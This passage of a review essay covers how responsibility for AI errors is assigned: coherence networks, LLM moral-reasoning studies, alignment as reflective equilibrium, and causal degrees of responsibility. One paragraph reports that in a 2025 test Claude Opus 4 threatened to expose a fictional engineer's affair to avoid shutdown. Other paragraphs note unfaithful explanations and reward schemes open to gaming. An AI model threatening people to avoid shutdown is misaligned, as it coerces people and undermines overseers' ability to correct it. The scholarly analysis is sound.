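They also proved that finding the highest score is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always finds it. A program that tried every combination of verdicts on 100 claims would have to check about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Ge and Zhu's 30 claims allow only about a billion, which an ordinary computer could check one by one. They nevertheless use one of Thagard and Verbeurgt's approximations, which treats the claims as a small neural network. Nobody has proved that this method always finds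 the best score, or even that it always stops. However, Thagard's program ECHO settled within 200 rounds on every network he had tried, including some with more than 150 propositions.

*Computational models of ethical decision-making* (Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker, 2017) had already combined Thagard's theory with reflective equilibrium. Its method considers several ethical principles at once and manages conflicts between them according to context. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) describes the method's purpose as supporting the development of an artificial ethical adviser and the design of decision-making models. Yilmaz and colleagues were therefore concerned with deciding what to do, whereas Ge and Zhu use the same approach afterwards to decide who was at fault.

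### How the claims influence one another

The program gives each claim a value between −1 and 1 and updates all the values at once, round after round. It first works out each claim's net input, by adding up the values of the claims that support it and subtracting the values of those that conflict with it. With Ge and Zhu's settings, the rule is:

```
if the net input is positive:
    new value = 0.95 × old value + net input × (1 − old value)
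otherwise:
    new value = 0.95 × old value + net input × (old value + 1)
```

The factor of 0.95 is the decay term. A claim with no net input loses 5% of its value each round, so less than half is left after 14 rounds. The second part of the rule moves the claim's value towards 1 or −1, in smaller steps as it approaches that limit. When the values stop changing, the program accepts every claim with a value above 0 and rejects the rest.

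Suppose that the design error starts at 0.8 and the two claims about the developer start almost neutral, at 0.01 and −0.01. These are the values Ge and Zhu use for the three claims in their first scenario. With only the two links described above, the values change as follows:

| | Design error | Developer responsible | Developer not responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| After one round | 0.76 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
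| After two rounds | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.81 |
| Settled | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.95 |

The claim about the design error first strengthens the claim that the developer is responsible. In the next round, the responsibility claim weakens its opposite and strengthens the claim about the design error.

A weight of 1 is high for this rule. In *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997), ECHO uses 0.04 for supporting links and −0.06 for conflicting ones, because strong supporting links can make the values oscillate. Suppose a claim has three supporters that have settled at 1. With weights of 1, the claim's new value is 3 minus 2.05 times its old one. From 0.9, the value goes to 1.16, 0.63, 1.70 and then −0.49, so the program would accept the claim and then reject it. Ge and Zhu report that their networks settled, so their simulator presumably cuts values off at 1 and −1, although the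 algorithm they published has no such step.

### Surveys and software tests

Ge and Zhu set the starting values in two ways. For ethical, theoretical and regulatory claims, they propose averaging people's ratings of how far they agree, from −1 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). Investigators could also use expert opinion, regulators' recommendations or academic research. If 60% of the public strongly agree that developers who mislead doctors should be held responsible and 40% strongly disagree, the claim starts at 0.2. If the public is evenly split between the two extremes, the claim starts at 0, just as it would if nobody had a view either way.

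*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro, 2026) reports judgements of the kind such a survey might use. Participants saw the developer as highly causal, even though the developer was far from the outcome in the causal chain. The developer's presence lowered the causal responsibility they assigned to the human user but not to the AI. In a survey about a wrong diagnosis, answers about the doctor might therefore depend on whether the survey included the developer. Carro's participants were also judging causes, and might have answered differently about blame.

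Ge and Zhu suggest using a hypothesis test to set the starting value of a factual claim. If the developer states that the algorithm has no error, for example, investigators run it repeatedly and compare how likely the results are if the statement is true and if it is false, taking the developer's reputation into account. The test yields a probability *P*, and the starting value is 2*P* − 1. A probability of 0.9 that there is a design error becomes 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.

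However, Ge and Zhu's formula for *P* actually calculates how often the test would detect a false statement. Suppose 10 algorithms out of 100 have a serious error, and the test detects 90% of the faulty ones but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It then flags nine faulty algorithms and nine sound ones. A flagged algorithm has only a 50% chance of being faulty, so the claim that it has a design error should start at 0, but under Ge and Zhu's formula it would start at 0.8. The remedy is to use the probability that the algorithm is faulty given the test results.

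### Three verdicts on one incident

Ge and Zhu ran their network of 30 claims three times, changing only a few starting values each time:

| Scenario | Starting values | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators find a design error | Design error: 0.8 instead of 0.1 | The developer and the doctor |
| Investigators find malpractice by the doctor | Operational malpractice: 0.6 instead of 0.01; wrong judgement by the doctor: 0.2, as before | The doctor alone |
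| Society believes in collective responsibility | Two claims that express this belief: 0.8 instead of −0.2 and 0 | No individual |

In the first scenario, the doctor shares responsibility because the accepted claims include a professional duty to exercise careful judgement even when the AI is wrong. The AI is not responsible, because Ge and Zhu assumed that the public mostly rejects the claim that AI is a moral agent. They gave that claim a starting value of −0.3 and its opposite 0.3.

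In the second scenario, two analogies strengthen the case against the doctor. In ordinary medicine, doctors are responsible for their own malpractice, and in the Uber crash, responsibility fell on the test operator rather than the developer of the algorithm. Porter and colleagues treat the Uber crash as a warning about moral crumple zones, but in Ge and Zhu's network it supports blaming the person closest to the machine. Reasoning by analogy carries the earlier verdict into the new case even if that verdict was unfair.

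The third scenario changes only what people believe, and perhaps what a government makes them accept, without adding any facts about the algorithm or the doctor. Ge and Zhu see this as a practical way to close the responsibility gap, with a common fund to compensate patients. Such a fund may be good policy for deciding who pays, but a careless doctor could still deserve blame after it had paid.

### Reversing every verdict

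The best verdicts on the three claims were to accept the design error and the developer's responsibility, and to reject the claim that the developer is not responsible. The opposite verdicts do just as well:

| Verdicts | Supporting link | Conflicting link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the design error, accept "responsible", reject "not responsible" | Satisfied: both accepted | Satisfied: one accepted, one rejected | 2 |
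| Reject the design error, reject "responsible", accept "not responsible" | Satisfied: both rejected | Satisfied: one accepted, one rejected | 2 |

Reversing every verdict leaves the score of any network unchanged, however large the network, because whether a link is satisfied depends only on whether its two claims have the same verdict. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in their textbook chapter *Coherence*, call this the symmetry property. They point out that someone who reversed all their beliefs, and now thought that the Moon was made of cheese and that Amsterdam was not the Dutch capital, would be exactly as coherent as before. Ge and Zhu do not discuss the property, but it applies to their network too. In the design-error scenario, reversing every verdict would clear the developer and the doctor and hold the AI responsible, with the same score as the result they report.

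The update rule does not favour either side. If every starting value changes sign, every net input does too. Because the limits are 1 and −1, the two lines of the rule are mirror images, so each new value is exactly the negative of what it would have been. If the design error starts at −0.8 and the claims about the developer start at −0.01 and 0.01, they settle at −0.95, −0.97 and 0.95, which means the developer is now not responsible.

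The starting values therefore determine which claims the program accepts, and they may come from sources of very different quality. Suppose the claim that the algorithm had a design error starts at 0.8, based on tests, and the claim that the developer is responsible starts at 0. The claim that the developer is not responsible starts at 0.9, the average from a survey in which almost everyone strongly agreed with it. With the same two links, the program concludes that the developer is not responsible. Because of the survey, it also rejects the design error claim, even though the tests supported it. If the survey average had been 0.7, the program would have accepted the design error claim and held the developer responsible.

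### Giving evidence priority

Thagard's own programs are less vulnerable to this problem. One of the principles behind ECHO is data priority, which holds that propositions describing observations have some acceptability of their own. As Thagard describes it, the network contains an evidence unit whose value is always 1, with a supporting link to each observation. All the other units typically start at 0. Support spreads from the evidence unit to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them.

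In the example, this adds a supporting link between the evidence unit and the design error. Because the program always accepts the evidence unit, accepting the design error now satisfies a third link, which raises the score of the verdict against the developer to 3. The reverse verdict still scores 2. If values are cut off at 1 and −1, the new link also stops the survey average of 0.9 from overturning the test result.

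Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem. A pure one favours no claims, a foundational one guarantees that certain claims are accepted, and a discriminating one favours certain claims but allows them to be rejected if they fit badly with the rest. ECHO's problems are discriminating, which would suit a medical investigation because tests can be wrong. Ge and Zhu come close to this when they require every claim to have some justification of its own. But in their program that justification affects only the starting value, which decays like any other, so the problem it solves is a pure one.

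Evidence can break the tie only where it bears on the question. It can help to establish whether the algorithm had an error, but no observation settles whether individuals should bear the blame or society should share it. A survey can show what people think about this, but not whether they are right. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that it is even harder in ethics than elsewhere to show that a coherent view matches reality.

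### Adaptivity as a defence

Critics of reflective equilibrium call it arbitrary because the result depends on initial beliefs. Ge and Zhu argue that this dependence, which they call adaptivity, is an advantage when assigning responsibility. As technology, regulations and public attitudes change, investigators can run the program again with new values. A fixed framework, they say, would stop matching people's understanding and could be exploited by malicious actors. They claim only that the result's claims support one another and that people would find it acceptable, not that it is necessarily true. They leave the final judgement to humans.

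This is a reasonable defence of changing the rules for future incidents, but a weaker one for an incident that has already happened. Two hospitals that surveyed different populations might reach opposite verdicts on identical errors, and neither verdict would show that the other was mistaken. The argument about malicious actors can also be used against this defence, since a developer facing an investigation could pay for a campaign to change public opinion before the survey.

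Averaging people's opinions also doesn't guarantee a result everyone accepts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that simulated agents who reasoned separately seldom reached the same equilibrium. Ge and Zhu get a single equilibrium because they combine people's opinions before the reasoning starts, so the result may differ from what any of them would have concluded on their own.

### Doubts about coherence itself

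Most of the relevant criticism concerns the theory of coherence that Ge and Zhu rely on, and discussion of their own model is hard to find. Blokpoel and van Rooij report two objections. Elijah Millgram argued that the theory confuses maximising coherence with approximating the truth, and Thagard later replied. Van Rooij and Todd Wareham showed that a set of verdicts can score almost as well as the best set and still be arbitrarily different from it. This is a serious problem if the verdicts concern blame, because an approximation with a nearly perfect score might blame the wrong person. For 30 claims, checking every combination of verdicts would avoid this, though each of the best combinations would still have an opposite that scores equally well.

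Links between pairs also cannot express every conflict. For example, the program might assess three claims about the wrong diagnosis: either the developer or the doctor is responsible, the developer is not, and the doctor is not. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their method does not handle conflicts among three or more claims. So the program could accept all three and leave a responsibility gap, with no link to represent the conflict.

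Supporting links work in both directions, so if investigators find no design error, the link counts against the claim that the developer is responsible. This makes sense if a design error was the only reason to blame the developer, but the developer might also have given the doctor misleading instructions. Someone would have to add the claim about the instructions and its links by hand.

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns, in discussing language models, that optimisation is not by itself reflective equilibrium, because optimisation looks for the best solution to a goal already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium involves revising the principles and judgements themselves. Ge and Zhu's program can reject a principle but cannot reword it or add an exception. People have to make those changes between runs, as Ge and Zhu recommend.

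Jonker and colleagues would give people a larger role throughout. They write that wide reflective equilibrium does not offer anything like an algorithm for moral decisions, and propose that humans and AI systems reflect together, with a human making the final decision about any change to the system. Other researchers have continued to automate coherence, for example in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), which cites both Thagard and Yilmaz.

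### Who, but not how much

Ge and Zhu state that their method identifies who should be responsible but does not measure how responsible anyone is. In the design-error scenario, a hospital could not use it to divide compensation between the developer and the doctor. The final values measure how strongly the network supports each claim, not each agent's share of responsibility. In the three-claim example, the claim that the developer is responsible settles at a slightly higher value than the claim that there was a design error because it has two links instead of one. Methods that calculate shares of responsibility start from what each agent did and could have done.

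The network can represent that information only as further claims. Suppose the doctor had no access to the original scans and could not have noticed that the diagnosis was wrong. An investigator would have to think of this excuse, add it as a claim, link it to the doctor's innocence and give it a starting value, because the program would not infer that the doctor is excused.

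## Language models as moral reasoners

Ge and Zhu's program and the systems before it all depend on people to supply their duties, rules or claims. Brophy (2025) points out in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that the number of cases a designer has to consider grows exponentially with the number of circumstances that can matter. A large language model, which learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, does not need a list of duties, rules or claims. It accepts a description in ordinary words and can respond to details that no designer thought of.

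### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried to teach a language model moral judgement directly. They started with a model already specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million of crowdworkers' judgements about everyday situations. The resulting model, Delphi, takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

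Small changes to the description of an action can change Delphi's verdict. Delphi judges killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. It also judges ignoring the boss's phone call during working hours to be wrong, but ignoring it because of a meeting to be okay.

Delphi gave the crowdworkers' answer for 92.8% of the judgements from the same collection that were not in its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model. The comparison favours Delphi, which had learned the crowdworkers' habits from the rest of the collection. The score measures agreement with people's opinions, which can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues accept this and call Delphi a descriptive model.

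Jiang and colleagues relate Delphi to two stages in Rawls's work. In 1951 Rawls proposed a procedure that looks for patterns in many people's moral judgements. In 1971 he added constraints from theory, so that a principle of justice could overrule a widely held belief. Delphi implements only the 1951 procedure, so if most of the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, nothing in the model would correct it. The public sent an online version more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is prone to pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

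Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that general training turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. Some researchers had concluded that language models would need explicit moral textbooks. Instead, developers trained models on internet text, then to follow instructions, and then to give answers that people prefer. Researchers now ask how to steer the resulting moral reasoning and whether it is as good as it looks.

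### Rewarding a moral framework

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to make a model adopt one moral framework and apply it to new cases. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about 680 dilemmas, each with two options, on which human annotators had disagreed. It reasoned about each dilemma in three ways: as a utilitarian, who tries to produce the most good; as a deontologist, who tries to meet obligations and avoid forbidden acts; and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what kind of person to be. They used Claude's choices as the correct answers. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill the soldier, and the other two were to refuse.

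An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each framework. For each dilemma, the model writes four answers, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

| Feature of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the framework's option | +3 |
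| Chooses the other option | −1 |
| Makes no clear choice | −3 |
| Uses a keyword associated with the framework | +0.3 each, up to 2 in total |

A wrong choice can therefore earn at most 1 point, while a right choice earns at least 3. An and Du conclude that the model cannot gain by using the right vocabulary while choosing the wrong option. But when all four answers choose the same option, their scores differ only because of the keywords, so the training rewards vocabulary alone, whether or not the words contribute to the argument.

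The test prompts did not mention any framework. Two of the three training runs changed the model's leanings considerably:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, although the starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve.

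To get these scores, An and Du calculate what share of each framework's options the model chooses, then use a function called softmax to turn the three shares into numbers that add up to 1. The scores are therefore not success rates, and softmax can magnify the differences between the shares. At a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that chose 90% of the utilitarian options, 48% of the deontological ones and 52% of the virtuous ones would get the scores in the second row.

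The results may also be inflated because An and Du report the best score at any point in training, which they found using the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined. The order of the options may have inflated the results too. In the dilemmas An and Du analysed, the deontological answer was the first option 74.7% of the time and the utilitarian answer 58.5%. So where the two differed, the utilitarian answer was more often the second option, and a model could have looked more utilitarian just by learning to favour second options.

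### Do the reasons match the choices?

An and Du show that rewards can change what a model chooses in unfamiliar dilemmas, but not that its written reasoning leads to the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined this link in 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models gave more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

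A language model acting as judge then sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People at stages 1 and 2 appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
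| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

Model size made little difference to the scores. Even Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that models have learned the language of mature moral judgement without the development that leads people to it.

High-stage language is weak evidence for this, because a philosophy lecturer would probably also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues describe a model's answers to different dilemmas as logically indistinguishable, but they showed only that the answers fell into similar stages. Answers at the same stage can make different arguments. For example, one stage 5 answer might appeal to a patient's right to the truth and another to the value of a life. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a possible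 circularity, because the training that makes models acceptable to people rewards much the same language that characterises Kohlberg's highest stages, and the models they used as judges had that training too.

Kasat and colleagues' comparison of models' reasons with their choices bears more directly on the question. The two broadly agreed in most models, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in large models with extra training in reasoning. This finding depends on assigning stages to choices, which is questionable because Kohlberg scored people's reasons, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug.

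Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments that provide firmer evidence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out the features of a question that determined its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found similar mismatches in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

### A more optimistic reading

Zhu and Lazar think that researchers have underestimated models' moral reasoning. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Even strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the requirements when they wrote free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had a different task, since they wrote checklists rather than analyses. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and an automated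 judge measured how much of the philosophers' content the models' checklists covered.

| Model | Free-form analysis | Model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also criticised the philosophers' wording. MoReBench's instructions require each item to reflect what most good answers would include, but many items required a particular line of argument or combined several points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the 11,450 items to make them more general. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

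Some of that rise was inevitable, since a more general requirement is easier to meet. The new scores also hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists do not test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations listed. No philosophers wrote free-form analyses for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

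Both studies found that small models perform almost as well as large ones. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign of learned rhetoric, while Zhu and Lazar take it as a sign that even small models have substantial moral knowledge. But the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that models can identify the considerations that matter, but they leave open whether models judge for the right reasons.

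Suppose a model advises a nurse to accept a resident's refusal of a heart tablet, citing the resident's autonomy. A researcher could test that explanation by describing the resident as confused, which should change the advice, and then by adding a sad but irrelevant story, which should leave it unaffected. Zhu and Lazar cite a study of this kind by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Models therefore seem good at finding moral considerations, but their explanations don't reliably show what decided the answer.

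### Is alignment a form of reflective equilibrium?

Developers use a series of training steps, which they call alignment, to make a model behave acceptably. After learning from raw text, the model learns from selected examples of good answers and then from people's rankings of its own answers. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model also criticises and rewrites its answers using a written list of principles, the constitution, and an AI system does much of the ranking. Brophy argues that this process has the structure of wide reflective equilibrium:

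| Reflective equilibrium | Alignment |
|---|---|
| First reactions | Raw text from the internet and books |
| Considered judgements | People's rankings and selected examples |
| Principles | The constitution, and the model's trained tendencies |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, and also the constitution |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of training and testing |

The comparison works best in the first two rows. People who rank answers filter out much of what is hasty or hateful in the raw text, as Rawls's conditions filter a person's first reactions.

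The constitution is harder to place, and Brophy lists it both as a set of principles and as a background theory. The difference matters because judgements must be able to overturn a principle, while a background theory needs independent support. Brophy acknowledges that a constitution lacks such support, since the developers provide it. The role of the model's outputs also changes. In the table, considered judgements come from people, but in Brophy's discussion of red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, the outputs themselves count as the considered judgements.

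If outputs are judgements and the constitution supplies the principles, each should be able to change the other. But when an output conflicts with the constitution, the training changes only the output. Beisbart and colleagues' program, by contrast, revises judgements and principles in turn. Brophy regards the fixed constitution as the main shortcoming of Constitutional AI and proposes a coherence score that would prompt people to review the constitution when outputs keep conflicting with it. Brophy accepts that the designers would then be doing the reflecting.

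One of Brophy's examples shows how much the two processes can differ. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy calls this a disequilibrium between the model's principles and its judgements. Yet nobody would treat the threat as a reason to reconsider the principle against doing harm. The output was wrong, and the only question was how to prevent it, which is a problem of getting a model to comply. Reflective equilibrium is instead a method for working out what the model should comply with.

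Brophy also hopes that the method's standing in philosophy can help justify the behaviour that alignment produces. That would require developers to revise their principles in light of cases and to show others how they did it.

### Revising answers and leaving principles alone

Changing a constitution is expensive if the model then needs retraining. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow whatever principles it receives at the time of use. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles, decides whether to revise it, and gives a final answer.

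During training, each prompt came with a random selection of principles from a pool of 125, so that the model would learn to apply principles in general instead of memorising a few. A second language model compared each final answer with its draft, and the training rewarded improvements. This second model also compared the drafts with the untrained model's answers, because otherwise the model being trained could have earned rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

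Bell and colleagues tried this on five models with principles not in the training pool. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained model, given the same principles, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. It preferred them to those of an untrained model instructed to criticise and revise its work in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. Human annotators also preferred the new method overall, but slightly less often than the judge did. Some of the advantage came from the trained models revising more often, which they did more than 90% of the time. When both methods revised, the advantage of the two Olmo models was within the margin of error.

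This is only half of reflective equilibrium, because the answers change but the principles stay the same. Bell and colleagues suggest that it makes the other half, revising the principles, easier for people, who can edit a principle and see the effect at once. For example, a nursing home might tell its assistant to respect every refusal of medicine, find that it accepts a refusal from a resident who believes the tablet is poison, and add an exception. The staff could also read the model's criticism of its draft to see how it interpreted the principle. However, Bell and colleagues warn that the final answer may not follow from the written reasoning.

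### Should anyone build moral machines?

A machine might reason well about morality and still be a bad thing to put in charge of moral decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons researchers give for building these agents and find none convincing.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the argument that moral machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and homes. They argue that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Corti, for example, checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also dispute the claim that robots need morality to avoid hurting people. Manufacturers, they point out, make lawnmowers safer by putting a guard over the blades, without giving the machines moral reasoning.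 They say a robot designed to prevent harm should be called "safe", and that calling it "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that moral machines would prevent misuse. A car that refuses to start for a driver who has been drinking might trap someone fleeing a violent partner. They argue that researchers would need a standard of moral truth to claim that machines would reason better than people. They add that people who handed their decisions over to machines might lose their own moral skills. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

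Eight researchers respond in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, and they do not all defend the same reasons. The Andersons write that they consider it inevitable only that autonomous machines will do things that matter morally. Ben Byford adds that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, come too fast for a person to make. Fabio Fossa argues that if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole job hands that judgement to the machine.

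Fossa's reply answers the Corti example well, since that example works only because an operator is there to decide. But the reply does not show that the machine itself must reason about ethics. Designers can sometimes settle the matter beforehand, as the team behind the care robot ALMI tried to do with its rules. Language models have made the moratorium harder to apply, because a general-purpose chatbot will discuss a moral dilemma with anyone who asks, even if its developer never advertised it as an ethical reasoner.

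### Sampling and choosing

Whether such a model could be responsible for what it does is a further question. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it could not:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard actions as one's own.
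3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a random draw then selects one. The draw makes the output unpredictable, but it does not make the model the author of the text. A model may produce, in one conversation, a statement that people ought to keep their promises and, in another, a defence of breaking them, without treating either as binding.

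Keshet's argument depends little on the contrast between sampling and choosing. Developers can switch off the randomness so that the model always selects the most likely word, and Keshet would still deny that it chooses. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which Keshet defends by describing how the models operate. Part of this description fits only the first phase of training. Keshet writes that training does not use sampling, but An and Du, and also Bell and colleagues, trained their models by sampling whole answers and rewarding the better ones. This does not prove that the models have commitments, but describing a mechanism cannot rule them out either, unless there is independent reason to think that no such mechanism could produce them. Keshet allows that human intentionality may itself have a physical basis.

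Functionalists judge moral agency by what a system does. Floridi and Sanders, for example, count anything as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and can adapt. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that such theories redefine moral agency without explaining why anyone should accept the new definition. John Danaher's test is whether a machine's behaviour is roughly equivalent to a person's. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* replies from virtue ethics that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons, and behaviour does not reveal why a machine acted.

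*Moral zombies* considers a more demanding functionalist, who would accept an algorithm as a moral agent if it responded to moral reasons, minimised harm, and changed its behaviour after criticism and punishment. One of the paper's replies is that engineers may never build a full equivalent of a human moral agent. The models in Shaw and colleagues' study fall short of the functionalist's standard, because irrelevant details changed their judgements. Better models might meet it, but Keshet's objection would apply however well a model behaved.

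### Reasoning well and being answerable

Distinguishing "moral agent" from "responsible agent" resolves some of the dispute. According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, more and more philosophers have separated the two since Floridi and Sanders did so, although the paper challenges the view that robots cannot be responsible. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* quotes the philosopher Anthony Beavers's definition of a moral agent as anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined", which sets no condition about blame. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, because it does not imply human intentions or moral responsibility.

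Suppose the nurse follows the model's advice and accepts the resident's refusal, and the resident ends up in hospital. The model may have given a better argument for respecting autonomy than the nurse could have. If the manager asks the model to explain its advice, it will give an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what led to the advice, and a second request may produce a different one.

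The model's skill might even make it harder to hold a person accountable. An and Du cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people used a language model's moral judgements to feel less responsible themselves. The nurse could say that the advice was well argued, the nursing home could say that it had bought a reputable product, and the developer could say that a nurse was supposed to decide. Even a good moral argument from the model would not establish how much each of them contributed to the harm.

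## Voters and polluting factories: measuring each agent's share

If Mr B beats Mr G 6–5, each of his voters made the difference, but if he wins 11–0, no single voter did. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) wanted a measure on which all of Mr B's voters help to cause his victory in both elections, but each bears less responsibility for the 11–0 win. They calculate responsibility from what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. Ge and Zhu's network could include this information only as further claims.

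### Causal models and votes

Chockler and Halpern start from a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a variable that is 1 for a vote for Mr B and 0 for a vote for Mr G. An equation makes Mr B the winner if at least six of these variables are 1. To see what would have happened if one person had voted differently, a researcher sets that person's variable to 0, keeps the other equations unchanged and recalculates the result.

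Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define causes. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either in the actual situation or after changes to other variables that the definition allows. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it is not a cause under this definition, provided the model has separate variables for each rock hitting the bottle.

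An agent who is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise the degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch to Mr G before any one of the remaining six could decide the election.

| Result | Other votes that must change | Degree for each of Mr B's voters |
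|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The same rule applies to the three robots that each brought a resident one extra tablet when two were enough to do harm. If one robot had held back, the harm would have depended on each of the other two, so each robot has a degree of 1/2.

The degrees do not add up to a fixed total. For Mr B's voters, the sum is 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so a court could not use the degrees directly to divide damages. Under American tort law, liability can also differ from these degrees. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each thrower has a degree of 1/2, but the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

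Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But it can miss differences that people care about. For example, it assigns a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

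Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give an example in which agents 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, as are agents 2 and 3. All three get a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although agent 3 belongs to both pairs. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes a similar objection, that the degree does not reflect how many causes an agent takes part in, even though this number is evidence of the agent's power over the outcome.

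### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one.

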